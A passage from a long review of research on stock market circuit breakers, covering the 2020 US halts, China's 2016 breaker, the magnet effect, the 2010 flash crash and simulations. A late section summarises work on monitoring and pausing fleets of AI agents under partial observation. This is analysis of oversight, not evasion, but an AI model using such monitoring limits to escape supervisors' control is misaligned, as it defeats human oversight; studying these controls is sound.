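In 2016 an advisory subcommittee suggested moving the first trigger back to 10 per cent, partly because of evidence from China that selling intensified near the limit there. The Working Group tested for this effect by looking at where the S&P 500 stopped falling. The index fell as much as 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020, short of the 7 per cent trigger, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March, short of the 13 per cent trigger. After each of the four halts it fell below the level at which trading had stopped. The group took this to mean that prices had stopped falling at levels unrelated to the triggers.

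This is weak evidence. A magnet effect concerns how fast a price approaches the threshold, and prices can easily keep falling after traders have rushed them down 7 per cent. The near miss on 16 March is also less informative than it looks. The index began its last slide at about 3:25 p.m., when a fall of 13 per cent would no longer have stopped trading. Since it closed 12 per cent down, it probably reached its low during that slide.

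The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy looked at speed instead, and thought that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But the official index is a poor guide to speed at the opening because, as Connault explains, it uses the previous closing price for every stock that has not yet traded that day. On 9 March a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7 per cent at about 9:10 a.m. Three seconds after the opening, 169 of the index's 369 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange still had no new price. The index therefore started at −3.6 per cent and took four minutes to reach −7, as more stocks began trading at prices that other traders had marked down long before. With up-to-date prices, the index would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01.

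The apparent rush towards the threshold on 9 March was therefore largely old news reaching the index. The same thing may have happened on 12 March, when futures had again hit their limit overnight, and on 16 March the approach lasted one second. Only the approach on 18 March was long enough to examine. The Working Group described that decline as gradual, and in the five minutes before the halt the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. The federation's researchers also found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. This suggests there was no rush on 18 March, but that was only one afternoon, and traders knew that a halt at 7 per cent would last only 15 minutes. Nobody has seen how Americans trade when the index is down almost 20 per cent and a halt could stop them trading until the next day.

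### The missing comparison

The larger problem is that nobody can observe the same day without the halt. The prices recorded on 9 March are consistent with three possibilities. If the S&P 500 would have fallen 12 per cent without the halt, the halt prevented a third of the fall. If it would have fallen 8 per cent anyway, the halt achieved nothing, and if it would have started to recover after falling 7 per cent, the halt did harm.

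Bauguess (2020), in *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic*, acknowledged that nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. He still judged the first two a success, because prices had been in free fall before them and moved in both directions afterwards, and because this pattern seemed to repeat at the second halt. Repetition makes a coincidence less likely, but both halts came just after the opening. The Working Group noted that the first 15 minutes of trading are often the most volatile of the day, so a market that stopped at 9:34 and restarted at 9:49 would probably have been calmer by 9:49 even without a halt.

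Comparing different stocks doesn't solve the problem, because a market-wide halt stops all US stocks. Li and Yao used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The second group can be similar stocks that keep trading when only a single stock is halted. A comparison group for a market-wide halt has to come from other days or other markets, with different news.

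Days on which the market almost reached the trigger may offer a better comparison, but there are very few. Between the introduction of the present rule and the Working Group's report, the S&P 500 fell 6 per cent or more on only five days, and trading stopped on four of them. On the fifth, 11 March, traders knew that a halt was possible and may have changed their behaviour, so that day does not show what happens without a rule. Central banks and governments were also announcing emergency measures throughout that month, and these may have caused some of the calm after a halt.

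Comparing countries raises similar problems. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that in 1987 some of the largest cumulative losses were in France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict circuit breakers. That is a good reason not to expect halts to prevent crashes, but it doesn't mean that the halts made the losses worse, since these countries also differed from others in many ways.

A milder rule gave researchers many more cases to study. From 1990, once the Dow had fallen 50 points in a day, traders who exploited price gaps between stocks and index futures could no longer sell the stocks at falling prices. A similar restriction on buying applied when the Dow rose 50 points. By 1997 the rule came into force more than once per trading day on average. The President's Working Group reviewed four statistical studies of it. The two with the most data found that volatility was weakly to moderately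 lower under the rule, and one of them also found that the rule cut this kind of trading by up to two-thirds. The other two, which had small samples, found some signs of higher volatility. These findings can't be applied directly to a complete halt, but they give little support to the idea that restricting trade greatly calms a market.

Halts in other countries are slowly adding to the number of cases. South Korea's exchange stopped its main stock market for 20 minutes on 5 August 2024, after the Kospi index had fallen more than 8 per cent. On 8 April 2025, during the worldwide fall in share prices that followed new American tariffs, Indonesia's exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes when its main index opened more than 9 per cent down. Both halts covered the whole market, so these episodes lack the same comparison as the American ones. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit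 breakers and market runs*, still described circuit breakers as "ill-understood and understudied".

Researchers can make the comparison in artificial markets. In the simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a stream of mistaken orders pushed the price down. A circuit breaker prevented most of the fall, and prices began to rise once the mistaken orders stopped. It worked better than a limit on price movements under some settings and about as well under others. But the simulated fall was a mistake by design, so preventing it was bound to be an improvement, whereas much of the fall in March 2020 may have been a justified response to the pandemic.

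Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested the cooling-off argument with people in a laboratory market. The investors worried that they might need cash later, and they received news about the true state of the market over time. When that news was poor in quality, circuit breakers could have perverse effects on how people traded. This matters for the original case for halts because investors on 19 October 1987 were acting on late reports of prices and trades.

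## China's four-day circuit breaker of January 2016

China had a market-wide circuit breaker for four trading days in January 2016, and it closed the market early on two of them. The American circuit breaker had closed the market early on one day in the 27 years since it was introduced.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced the circuit breaker in response to the crash of 2015. Between June and August that year, the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 per cent. The commission asked for public comments on a circuit breaker in September and announced the rule in December, to start on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 per cent from its previous close, up or down, all trading in stocks and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 per cent, trading would stop for the rest of the day. The market normally trades from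 9:30 to 11:30 a.m. and from 1 to 3 p.m.

The times in this table come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues), except for the reopening times, which follow from the length of the halt.

| Date | Index down 5%, trading halted | Trading resumed | Index down 7%, market closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
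| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January people could trade for only about 13 minutes. The commission suspended the rule that day, with effect from 8 January. The market lost more than 10 per cent of its value in four days.

### Two percentage points

When trading resumed, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading until the next day. In the United States, the market has to fall another 6 points after the first halt to trigger a second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

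China's regulators had little room for a wider gap. Since December 1996 an ordinary Chinese share has not been able to trade more than 10 per cent above or below its previous close, and the limit for companies under special treatment was 5 per cent. If no share can fall more than 10 per cent in a day, neither can the index, so thresholds of 13 or 20 per cent could never have been reached. For the same reason, the circuit breaker could reduce the largest possible one-day fall by at most 3 percentage points, yet it restricted trading much more severely than the price limits did. When one share reaches its limit, its owner can still sell at the limit price if she finds a buyer, and she can sell her other shares as usual. After a market-wide closure she can't sell anything, so she has a reason to sell before the closure, especially if some of her shares have already reached their limits and have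 no buyers.

The index fell faster after the halts. On 4 January it took 132 minutes of trading to lose 5 per cent and then less than 7 minutes to lose another 2, about eight times as fast. On 7 January it fell roughly five times as fast after the halt as before. But some of the selling after each halt might otherwise have happened during it. If the 15 minutes of the halt are included, the index still fell about two and a half times as fast after 1:12 p.m. on 4 January as it had on average before then, but on 7 January it fell more slowly than before the halt. The timing therefore fits a rush to sell better on the first day than on the second, and it does not rule out bad news on either.

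### How an expected halt moves the price

The magnet effect is easiest to see with people who must trade for reasons unrelated to the shares' value. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models such traders over two periods. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over both. When a halt looks likely, they bring their orders forward, even though this is a worse way to trade. This makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

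In a made-up example, a trader needs to sell 100 shares today. Large orders push the price down, so selling all 100 at once costs her $100 in worse prices, while two lots of 50 cost $25 each. If the market closes before she sells the second lot, that lot costs her $200 instead. If the probability of a closure is p, splitting the order costs her 50 + 175p dollars on average. This exceeds $100 when p is above about 29 per cent, so she then sells everything at once, even though she has learned nothing new about the companies. Her order lowers the index slightly and raises p for the next trader.

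This is a self-fulfilling forecast of the halt. The strength of the feedback also varies. A trader's order hardly affects the chance of a closure when the index is down 1 per cent, but may have a large effect when it is down 6.8 per cent.

Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers a large market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders move to the smaller market, where prices become more volatile. The large market becomes less volatile but also harder to trade in. A regulator who watched only the large market would therefore judge the halt too favourably.

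Subrahmanyam's traders have a fixed need to trade. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) instead derived the selling from investors' ordinary decisions about risk. The set-up is clearest in an earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). Two groups of investors trade a single stock that pays out at the end of the day, and disagree about how fast the payout is growing. One group estimates the growth rate correctly, while the other raises its estimate after good news and lowers it after bad news. While the market is open, whichever group is more optimistic borrows from the other to buy extra stock, and sells some of it if the price falls.

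If the market closes, the optimists can no longer sell, and the payout might drop so far before the end of the day that a borrower could not repay. Investors in the model will not accept any risk of losing everything, so the optimists have to pay off all their loans before the closure by selling stock to the pessimists. The pessimists then have no one to lend to and can hold only stock. They will put all their wealth into it only if the price is low enough to suit their gloomier view. The pessimists therefore set the price at the closure, however few of them there are.

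Suppose optimists think the stock is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 90. If the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the price in an open market is about 99, and a closure lowers it to 90. If they own half the wealth, the open-market price is about 95, so a closure lowers it by only about 5. Chen and colleagues found it surprising that the effect is larger when the group of pessimists is small.

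Investors anticipate this, so the price falls before trading halts. Bad news lowers the expected payout and makes a closure more likely, which moves the price closer to the pessimists' value. Volatility therefore rises sharply near the threshold. Returns also become negatively skewed, so large falls are more likely than equally large rises. Trading volume rises as the optimists reduce their debts early. The circuit breaker barely changes the chance of reaching the threshold when the price is far from it. It raises that chance by more as the price gets closer, until the price is so close that it would almost certainly have reached the threshold without the circuit breaker.

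According to Chen and colleagues, volatility increases more early in the day, when a closure would last longer. That fits 7 January, when the market closed about a minute after reopening, compared with six minutes on the afternoon of 4 January. But traders had already seen the first closure by 7 January, which may also explain the difference. The model suits China's 7 per cent threshold, which closed the market for the day, better than a 15-minute halt, because the market in the model stays closed until the payout.

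The draft also finds that a circuit breaker makes very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer but can increase volatility within the day, so whether it seems to work depends on the measure. It further finds that a regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it.

In the published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues found that a halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on why they trade. The 2017 draft had concluded that a halt leaves them worse off because it stops them from sharing risk. A halt blocks useful trades when people trade mainly to pass risk to someone better able to bear it. When some people's irrational beliefs drive most of the trading, a halt can protect those people from bets they would regret. A halt could therefore make prices more volatile and still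 leave investors better off. This is relevant to China, where individual investors dominate trading, but price data alone are not enough to determine why people were trading.

### What the data show

To test the model, Chen and colleagues used trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the American index, and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports, from an interview with Chen, that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of large falls all rose as the market approached the threshold, and that the rise in volatility accelerated near it.

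These patterns match the predictions, and studying approaches to the threshold avoids having to wait for halts, which are very rare. But the closer the market is to the threshold, the further it has already fallen that day, and markets tend to be more volatile after large falls with or without a circuit breaker. The same rule was in force for almost the whole period, so the patterns alone can't separate the two explanations. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy formed a similar impression of March 2020, but that is even harder to rely on because index prices were outdated.

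Trading under China's circuit breaker can be compared with trading on days when there was no such rule. Jian and colleagues examined CSI 300 futures minute by minute from 4 to 7 January 2016 and did not find two of the three signs of a magnet effect they looked for. Even when the index was within one percentage point of the 5 per cent threshold, the futures price was about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility did not increase significantly.

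The third sign was a rise in sudden jumps, price moves too large for the current level of volatility to explain. There were 10 jumps in 624 minutes, a rate of 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.48 per cent in the last ten trading days of 2015. The jumps were also more than twice as large on average. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points. Trading volume also rose, while the quantity of orders waiting at the best prices stayed about the same, as one would expect if sellers were in a hurry and buyers had not withdrawn.

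Ten jumps are very few for a statistical model with fifteen explanatory variables. Jian and colleagues also ran the test on five trading days in June 2015, when the index twice fell more than 5 per cent with no circuit breaker in force. The link between jumps and distance was not statistically significant in June, which they took as evidence that the rule had caused the link in January. But the June link ran in the same direction and was a little under half as strong. For futures on an index of 50 large Shanghai companies, the link was stronger in June than in January, although not significant in either month. They also state that no major economic news arrived during the four days in January, though the Chinese currency was falling at the time.

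More importantly, the test leaves out everything after the index first fell 5 per cent on each day. Jian and colleagues had good reason to do this, since the halt itself would distort the results, but their evidence therefore does not cover the fall from 5 to 7 per cent, where a rush to sell would have been most likely.

In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) used returns on the index and on individual stocks, and found that prices accelerated towards the circuit breaker. On one of their measures, the pull of a stock's own 10 per cent limit was six times as strong once the market index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold.

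This figure concerns the upper limit. It comes from a small group of stocks that rose by the maximum while the rest of the market was collapsing, and only one of several measures of nearness produced it. Buyers of those stocks may have been hurrying to buy before the market closed, which would fit Subrahmanyam's account. The figure fits the model of Chen and colleagues less well, since their 2017 draft predicts that a halt triggered by rising prices makes the price less likely to reach the threshold. It also doesn't show whether sellers rushed towards the lower limits, where most of the losses were.

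Other studies of the same episode also disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes two of them. Hao (2016) found no magnet effect. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019) found that the halts neither reduced selling pressure nor slowed the fall, and that they worsened the imbalance between buy and sell orders for individual stocks. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts added to volatility and delayed price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect news. So there is more support for the view that the halts failed to calm the market than for the claim that they pulled it down, though it is hard to tell a useless halt from a harmful one when the market closed twice in four days.

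### Evidence from limits on single stocks

Single stocks reach their price limits often, so they provide far more data than the four-day circuit breaker. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, used every trade in ordinary mainland shares from 2000 to 2011 and found the opposite of a magnet effect. For each of the 85,725 occasions when a stock reached its limit, they tested whether a price move in one trade made another move in the same direction more likely. In about three-quarters of cases, a further move was significantly less likely. When a stock on its way to the upper limit rose by 0.1 per cent, the odds of another rise in the next trade were about 23 per cent lower. For a fall of the same size on the way to the lower limit, the odds of another fall were about 20 per cent lower.

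Wan and colleagues concluded that the limits help to stabilize the market, but their main test doesn't really measure this. Consecutive trades often reverse each other in any market, because some take place at the buyers' quoted price and others at the sellers' slightly higher one. If the limit were responsible, the reversals should be clearly stronger close to it. Wan and colleagues checked this and found only a small difference. For stocks rising in a bull market, the reduction in the odds was 21 per cent among trades at least 5 per cent above the previous close and 22.6 per cent among those at least 9 per cent above. Every stock in the sample went on to reach its limit that day, so the study can't show how many others turned back, or would have done so without a limit.

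Sifat and Mohamad list 33 empirical studies of the magnet effect, of which 21 found it and 12 did not. Of the studies on China, four found it and five did not. Only three of the 33 examine market-wide halts. Two are by Hao and by Wong and colleagues. The third, by Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), examined the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997 and found that traders cancelled an unusual number of buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow came close to its trigger. The President's Working Group had seen no clear magnet effect before the first halt, but its staff had looked at prices and trading volume.

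Sifat and Mohamad describe the academic consensus as "far from conclusive". Evidence for the effect is weaker in futures than in stocks, possibly because someone who cannot trade a future can often trade something similar. Twelve of the studies used only end-of-day prices, which cannot show a rush that lasts a few minutes. Most also had no way to tell what prices would have done without the limit. The majority of 21 to 12 is therefore weak evidence, particularly as the rules studied range from limits on orange juice futures to the closure of a whole country's stock market.

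### Designs that give traders less reason to rush

A shorter halt reduces the cost of being locked out. Suppose being stuck with 50 of her 100 shares for 15 minutes costs the trader in the example $60 instead of $200. Splitting the order then costs her at most $85, even if a halt is certain, so she never has a reason to sell everything at once. This may be why short interruptions seem less likely to draw prices toward their thresholds. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) covers 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues, and Sifat and Mohamad count it among the studies that found no magnet effect. China could have kept its thresholds at 5 and 7 per cent and replaced the closure with another short pause.

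Wider thresholds would also help, because the market would come near them on fewer days. Chen told Vereckey that the right width depends on how much prices normally move in response to real news, so China, whose market is more volatile, should have had wider thresholds than the United States, but its thresholds were narrower. The regulator could not have widened them much, however, without also relaxing the 10 per cent limits on single stocks.

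Chen also doubts that price should be the only trigger. He would prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. He thought the American market would probably have been fine without the halts of March 2020. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, studied one alternative in a mathematical model in which investors' expectations of a halt affect the price. With a price trigger, the rule's existence alone drew the price towards the threshold. A trigger based on volatility reduced this side effect. One plausible reason is that traders then have no fixed price to race towards, and a large but orderly fall need not stop the market. A burst of hurried selling would still raise volatility, though, so traders could set off this kind of halt too. The 2016 episode cannot test this model result because both Chinese thresholds were price levels.

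Giving the regulator some random discretion over when to halt also makes the trigger harder to anticipate. Subrahmanyam proposed this in a 1997 paper, which Sifat and Mohamad summarize. He was concerned that well-informed traders withdraw their orders when a halt is close, leaving fewer people to trade with. Unpredictable halts give up the main advantage of a fixed rule, that everyone knows in advance what will happen. But fixed rules also have drawbacks. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) argue that simple and transparent circuit breakers stop prices from reflecting news as it arrives and give traders bad incentives. They found systematic departures from fundamental prices in E-mini S&P 500 futures, mostly overshooting.

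Madhavan (1992) suggested that exchanges switch to periodic auctions, rather than stop trading, when trading costs and volumes reach unusual levels. In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them together at one price. A seller who missed one auction could sell in the next, and everyone could learn something from the prices about what others thought the shares were worth, which Chinese traders could not find out after 9:58 a.m. on 7 January.

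## Pauses of seconds and minutes for automated traders

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 never reached the threshold for a market-wide halt, but it did trigger a five-second pause in E-mini S&P 500 futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) at 2:45:28 p.m. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the contract lost nearly 5 per cent in the three and a half minutes before the pause and was back at its earlier level by 2:55. Five seconds is too short for anyone to read the news or telephone a client, so if the pause ended the crash, it did not do so by giving people time to think.

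### The order book at 2:45:28

Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), quotes the official report on that afternoon by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to the report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as the market became busier. The exchange's own account, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), shows that volume in the five minutes from 2:40 was more than three times the volume in the five minutes from 2:30.

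By 2:45 investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts net, and investors adding to theirs had bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for other traders to buy, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the staff report. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to class 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell all day and hold very little at any time. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling stocks at the same time, which passed the fall on to the stock market.

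Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The mutual fund's program alone still had 40,000 contracts to sell. Traders had exchanged about 825 contracts a second over the previous five minutes, so the remaining buy orders were enough for little more than one second of trading.

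CME calls its mechanism Stop Logic. A stop order to sell takes effect automatically when the price falls to a set level. In a thin market, each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading if waiting stop orders would push the E-mini beyond a range of six index points, about 0.6 per cent at that day's low. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction restarts trading, as in a market-wide halt.

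This trigger depends on what the waiting orders would do next, and only indirectly on how far the price has already fallen. Like a trigger based on volatility, it probably weakens the magnet effect. It also provides a little direct evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which market-wide halts do not. Without the pause, some contracts would have traded beyond the six-point range almost at once unless new buy orders had arrived first, though how much further the price would have fallen is unknown.

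### What five seconds could change

At the pace of the previous few minutes, traders would have exchanged over 4,000 contracts in five seconds, about the most that the 16 high-frequency traders ever held combined. With trading stopped, new buy orders could accumulate instead of being used up by the next sale. CME Group (2010) gave this explanation, saying the pause let participants supply badly needed liquidity, though the exchange was defending its own mechanism. The staff report also found that buying interest rose and selling pressure partly eased.

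The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. Five seconds without trades cuts a minute's volume by about a twelfth, so the pause alone would have slowed the program by about 8 per cent for one minute. The high-frequency traders don't seem to have changed their behaviour much either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices on 6 May and on the three days before. A few of the relationships shifted during the recovery, but a joint test gave little evidence of a different trading pattern.

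That points to the buyers. Nautilus, a science magazine, says that in the minutes after the pause, firms saw the low prices as an opportunity and switched their trading systems back on. So people did make decisions, but mostly after the five seconds were over. The pause may only have needed to keep the price from collapsing until those firms returned.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the labeling of late trade data, rather than the pause, may have started the recovery. At about the time the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, began arriving later and later. Traders who didn't know the prices they saw were old had a good reason to withdraw their orders. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labeling began so soon after the pause that it is hard to tell which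 mattered. Aldrich and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the data to be corrected.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That seems right, because refilling an order book helps when the old price was about right. If a war has broken out, buyers first have to work out what the new price should be.

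### Limit up-limit down

Individual stocks fell further than the futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but this sent sellers to other venues with fewer buyers, and at 2:47:54 the shares traded at one cent. They had been worth about $40 a minute or two before. The rules obliged dealers to quote a price, so some had entered placeholder orders at a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

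The rule that followed, limit up-limit down, covers every American exchange. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, the rule forbids trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. The band extends 5, 10 or 20 per cent either side of that average, depending on the stock's price, with a separate formula for very cheap stocks. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes, and an auction restarts it.

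Because the band follows the price down, the rule limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. A stock that loses a steady 1.5 per cent a minute stays a little under 4 per cent below its five-minute average, so it can lose about a quarter of its value in 20 minutes without touching a 5 per cent band.

### Funds without their stocks: 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, the rule paused trading well over a thousand times. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks but trade like a single share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, traders buy the fund and sell the stocks, which closes the gap.

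Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of two stocks that both start the day at 100. One falls to 94 and keeps trading. Trading in the other stops at 95, and nobody knows whether it will reopen at 94 or 80. The fund is worth somewhere between 87 and 94. A trader who buys the fund at 90 cannot lock in a profit by selling the stopped stock, so she may wait until the fund costs 85. People who want to sell the stopped stock sell the fund instead. If the fund falls far enough to be stopped too, buyers who think it is cheap can't buy it. Subrahmanyam's satellite market works in much the same way, with selling moving to whatever is still open.

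Events that morning partly fit this explanation. According to the SEC's account, reprinted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the E-mini hit its own 5 per cent limit before the opening and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. Traders therefore lost their usual guide to stock prices just when they needed it. SPY opened 5.2 per cent down. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* quotes Paul Schatz, who runs an investment firm, as saying that some of his funds fell 40 per cent in ten minutes while the stocks they held were not yet trading. He tried to buy, but prices bounced back before he could enter his orders.

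But a delayed opening is not a pause under the rule, and Schatz's account fits delayed openings at least as well. Another person quoted in the article found it striking that most of the affected funds had little in common. The SEC drew no conclusion about the cause in its report. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), the regulator's economists still described the work they had commissioned on linked options and futures as exploratory. Pauses in some instruments and not others are a plausible reason for the funds' collapse, but nobody has measured how much of it they caused.

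### Simulated halts and price limits

In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, 1,000 simulated agents take turns placing orders for one share of a stock with a fixed true value of 10,000. Each agent forecasts the price from its distance to the true value, its recent trend and random noise. Agents weight these factors differently, but the trend can count for up to ten times as much as the other two, so the agents mostly forecast from one another's trades.

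For 30,000 turns, each order has a 15 per cent chance of turning into a mistaken sale at the best available price. Once the price is 1,000 to 3,000 points below what an agent considers fair, the agent may also sell to limit its losses. The chance of such a sale starts at 35 per cent and falls to zero as the agent works out that the true value has not changed.

Both rules come into force when the price moves by more than a set amount within a set number of turns. The circuit breaker then stops all orders for a while. The price limit lets trading continue, but changes any sell order below the limit into an order at the limit. The researchers tried 35 settings and ran each one 100 times. These are five of the results:

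| Move allowed (points) | Within (turns) | Average fall with circuit breaker | Average fall with price limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 207 | 302 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 315 | 315 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,222 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,954 | 2,194 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,054 | 2,054 |

The last row shows the fall when neither rule ever comes into force. Both rules work well only if the speed they permit (points divided by turns) is lower than the speed of the fall, which was about 0.05 points a turn. A price limit of 200 points in 1,000 turns made the fall slightly deeper than no rule did.

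The price limit's weakness comes partly from old orders. Unfilled sell orders last for 10,000 turns, and if the limit moves down sooner than that, they remain in the book at a series of earlier limits. Buyers have to fill these orders before the price can rise. When the researchers deleted orders outside the limit instead of moving them to it, the gap between the two rules in the first row shrank from 95 points to 3. With a limit of 50 points in 1,000 turns, the gap shrank only from 525 to 212, so old orders can't be the whole explanation.

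The circuit breaker works in this model because the mistaken orders end at a fixed turn, even if the market is closed for part of that time, and agents go on reconsidering the stock's value during a halt. Every halt therefore uses up some of the harmful period. If the faulty program instead stopped and restarted with the market, it would have just as many orders left to place after a halt as before. The researchers prefer circuit breakers only for mistaken orders in individual stocks.

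### Agents that learn nothing during a pause

If the passage of time alone has no effect, the run on the bank with g = 1.2 resumes where it stopped. Suppose the bank closes when forecasters expect withdrawals of 31.8 per cent. If they learn nothing while it is closed, withdrawals reach 42.2 per cent after it reopens, whether the closure lasted five seconds or a week.

New buyers can change this even if every program keeps its old rule. In a market, g depends partly on how many buy orders are waiting, because the same sale moves the price less when there are more of them. If g is 0.5 after the reopening, the next outcomes are 23.4, 19.2 and 17.1, approaching 15, so it is now harmless for the forecasters to keep copying the last outcome. This is the most natural interpretation of the five-second pause in 2010.

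New information does not reliably prevent another run. Suppose the forecasters discover during the closure that b is 10, and publish 10. If g is still 1.2 and depositors still expect 5, the run starts again. Withdrawals stay at 10 only if the depositors have also learned to expect 10.

A person can also switch a program off or on, but only if the pause is long enough for them to notice and act. Schatz's experience suggests that even several minutes may not be enough.

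### Circuit breakers for fleets of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this problem mathematically for fleets of AI agents that take consequential actions and share one underlying model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but don't write on its behalf. They treat circuit breakers as a problem of control under partial observation, in which a fleet's supervisor must decide when to intervene using only signals from monitors, without knowing the fleet's true state. CME's computer, by contrast, had data on every order waiting in the E-mini's book.

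Nagaraj and Lee group fleet failures into three classes by what the monitors can observe. They also derive a lower bound on detection errors that diversification does not remove, just as averaging many forecasts does not remove an error they all share. When agents respond to one another, total harm becomes a fixed point rather than a sum, with a multiplier that grows as agents defer more to their peers. The multiplier 1/(1 − g) in the bank model behaves similarly.

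They find that the chance of an irreversible event eventually happening is the same under every policy for monitoring and intervening while the agents run. It depends only on the underlying rate of such events, which has to be lowered in advance, for example by relying less on a single model. If the rate were 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one event in a year would be about 11 per cent, with or without a circuit breaker.

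The result follows from an assumption Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, which in effect says that no intervention during operation can change that rate. The assumption rules out a pause that lowers the rate by catching an agent just before an irreversible step. This is reasonable for steps that happen faster than any monitor can react, but many financial mistakes can be undone. After the flash crash, Nasdaq announced that it would cancel all trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price. A delay in pausing does less damage when trades can be cancelled. Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and their numbers as illustrative, and leave fitting the model to real deployments and markets as an open problem.

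None of these studies tested a halt on agents built on language models. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed instructions, and the simulated investors followed a formula. A language-model agent might use a pause to read the news or consult other agents, and could come back better informed or more convinced that everyone else was about to sell. An experimenter could test which happens in an artificial market by varying what the agents can read during the pause.

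## Shared errors among AI models: a simulated market and forecasting tests

A pause doesn't help much if every agent uses it to reach the same wrong conclusion, which is more likely if they all run on the same language model or read the same news. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, warns that the AI systems of most investment firms could all signal "sell" at once and set off a crash. In laboratory-style tests by Hansen and Lee (2025), AI agents relied mainly on private information rather than market trends, but agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. The obvious remedy is to use different models, but how much this helps depends on how closely the models' errors are related.

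### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of N forecasters makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they are identical. The group's average error is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives

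variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged, so ρσ² is a floor.

If σ is 1 percentage point in the bank model, the average forecast of 100 independent forecasters is typically off by 0.1 points. If ρ is 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.71 points, and even a million forecasters would hardly reduce that error. At g = 0.9, where feedback multiplies a lasting error by nine, the independent forecasters would shift withdrawals by about 0.9 points and the correlated ones by about 6.4 points.

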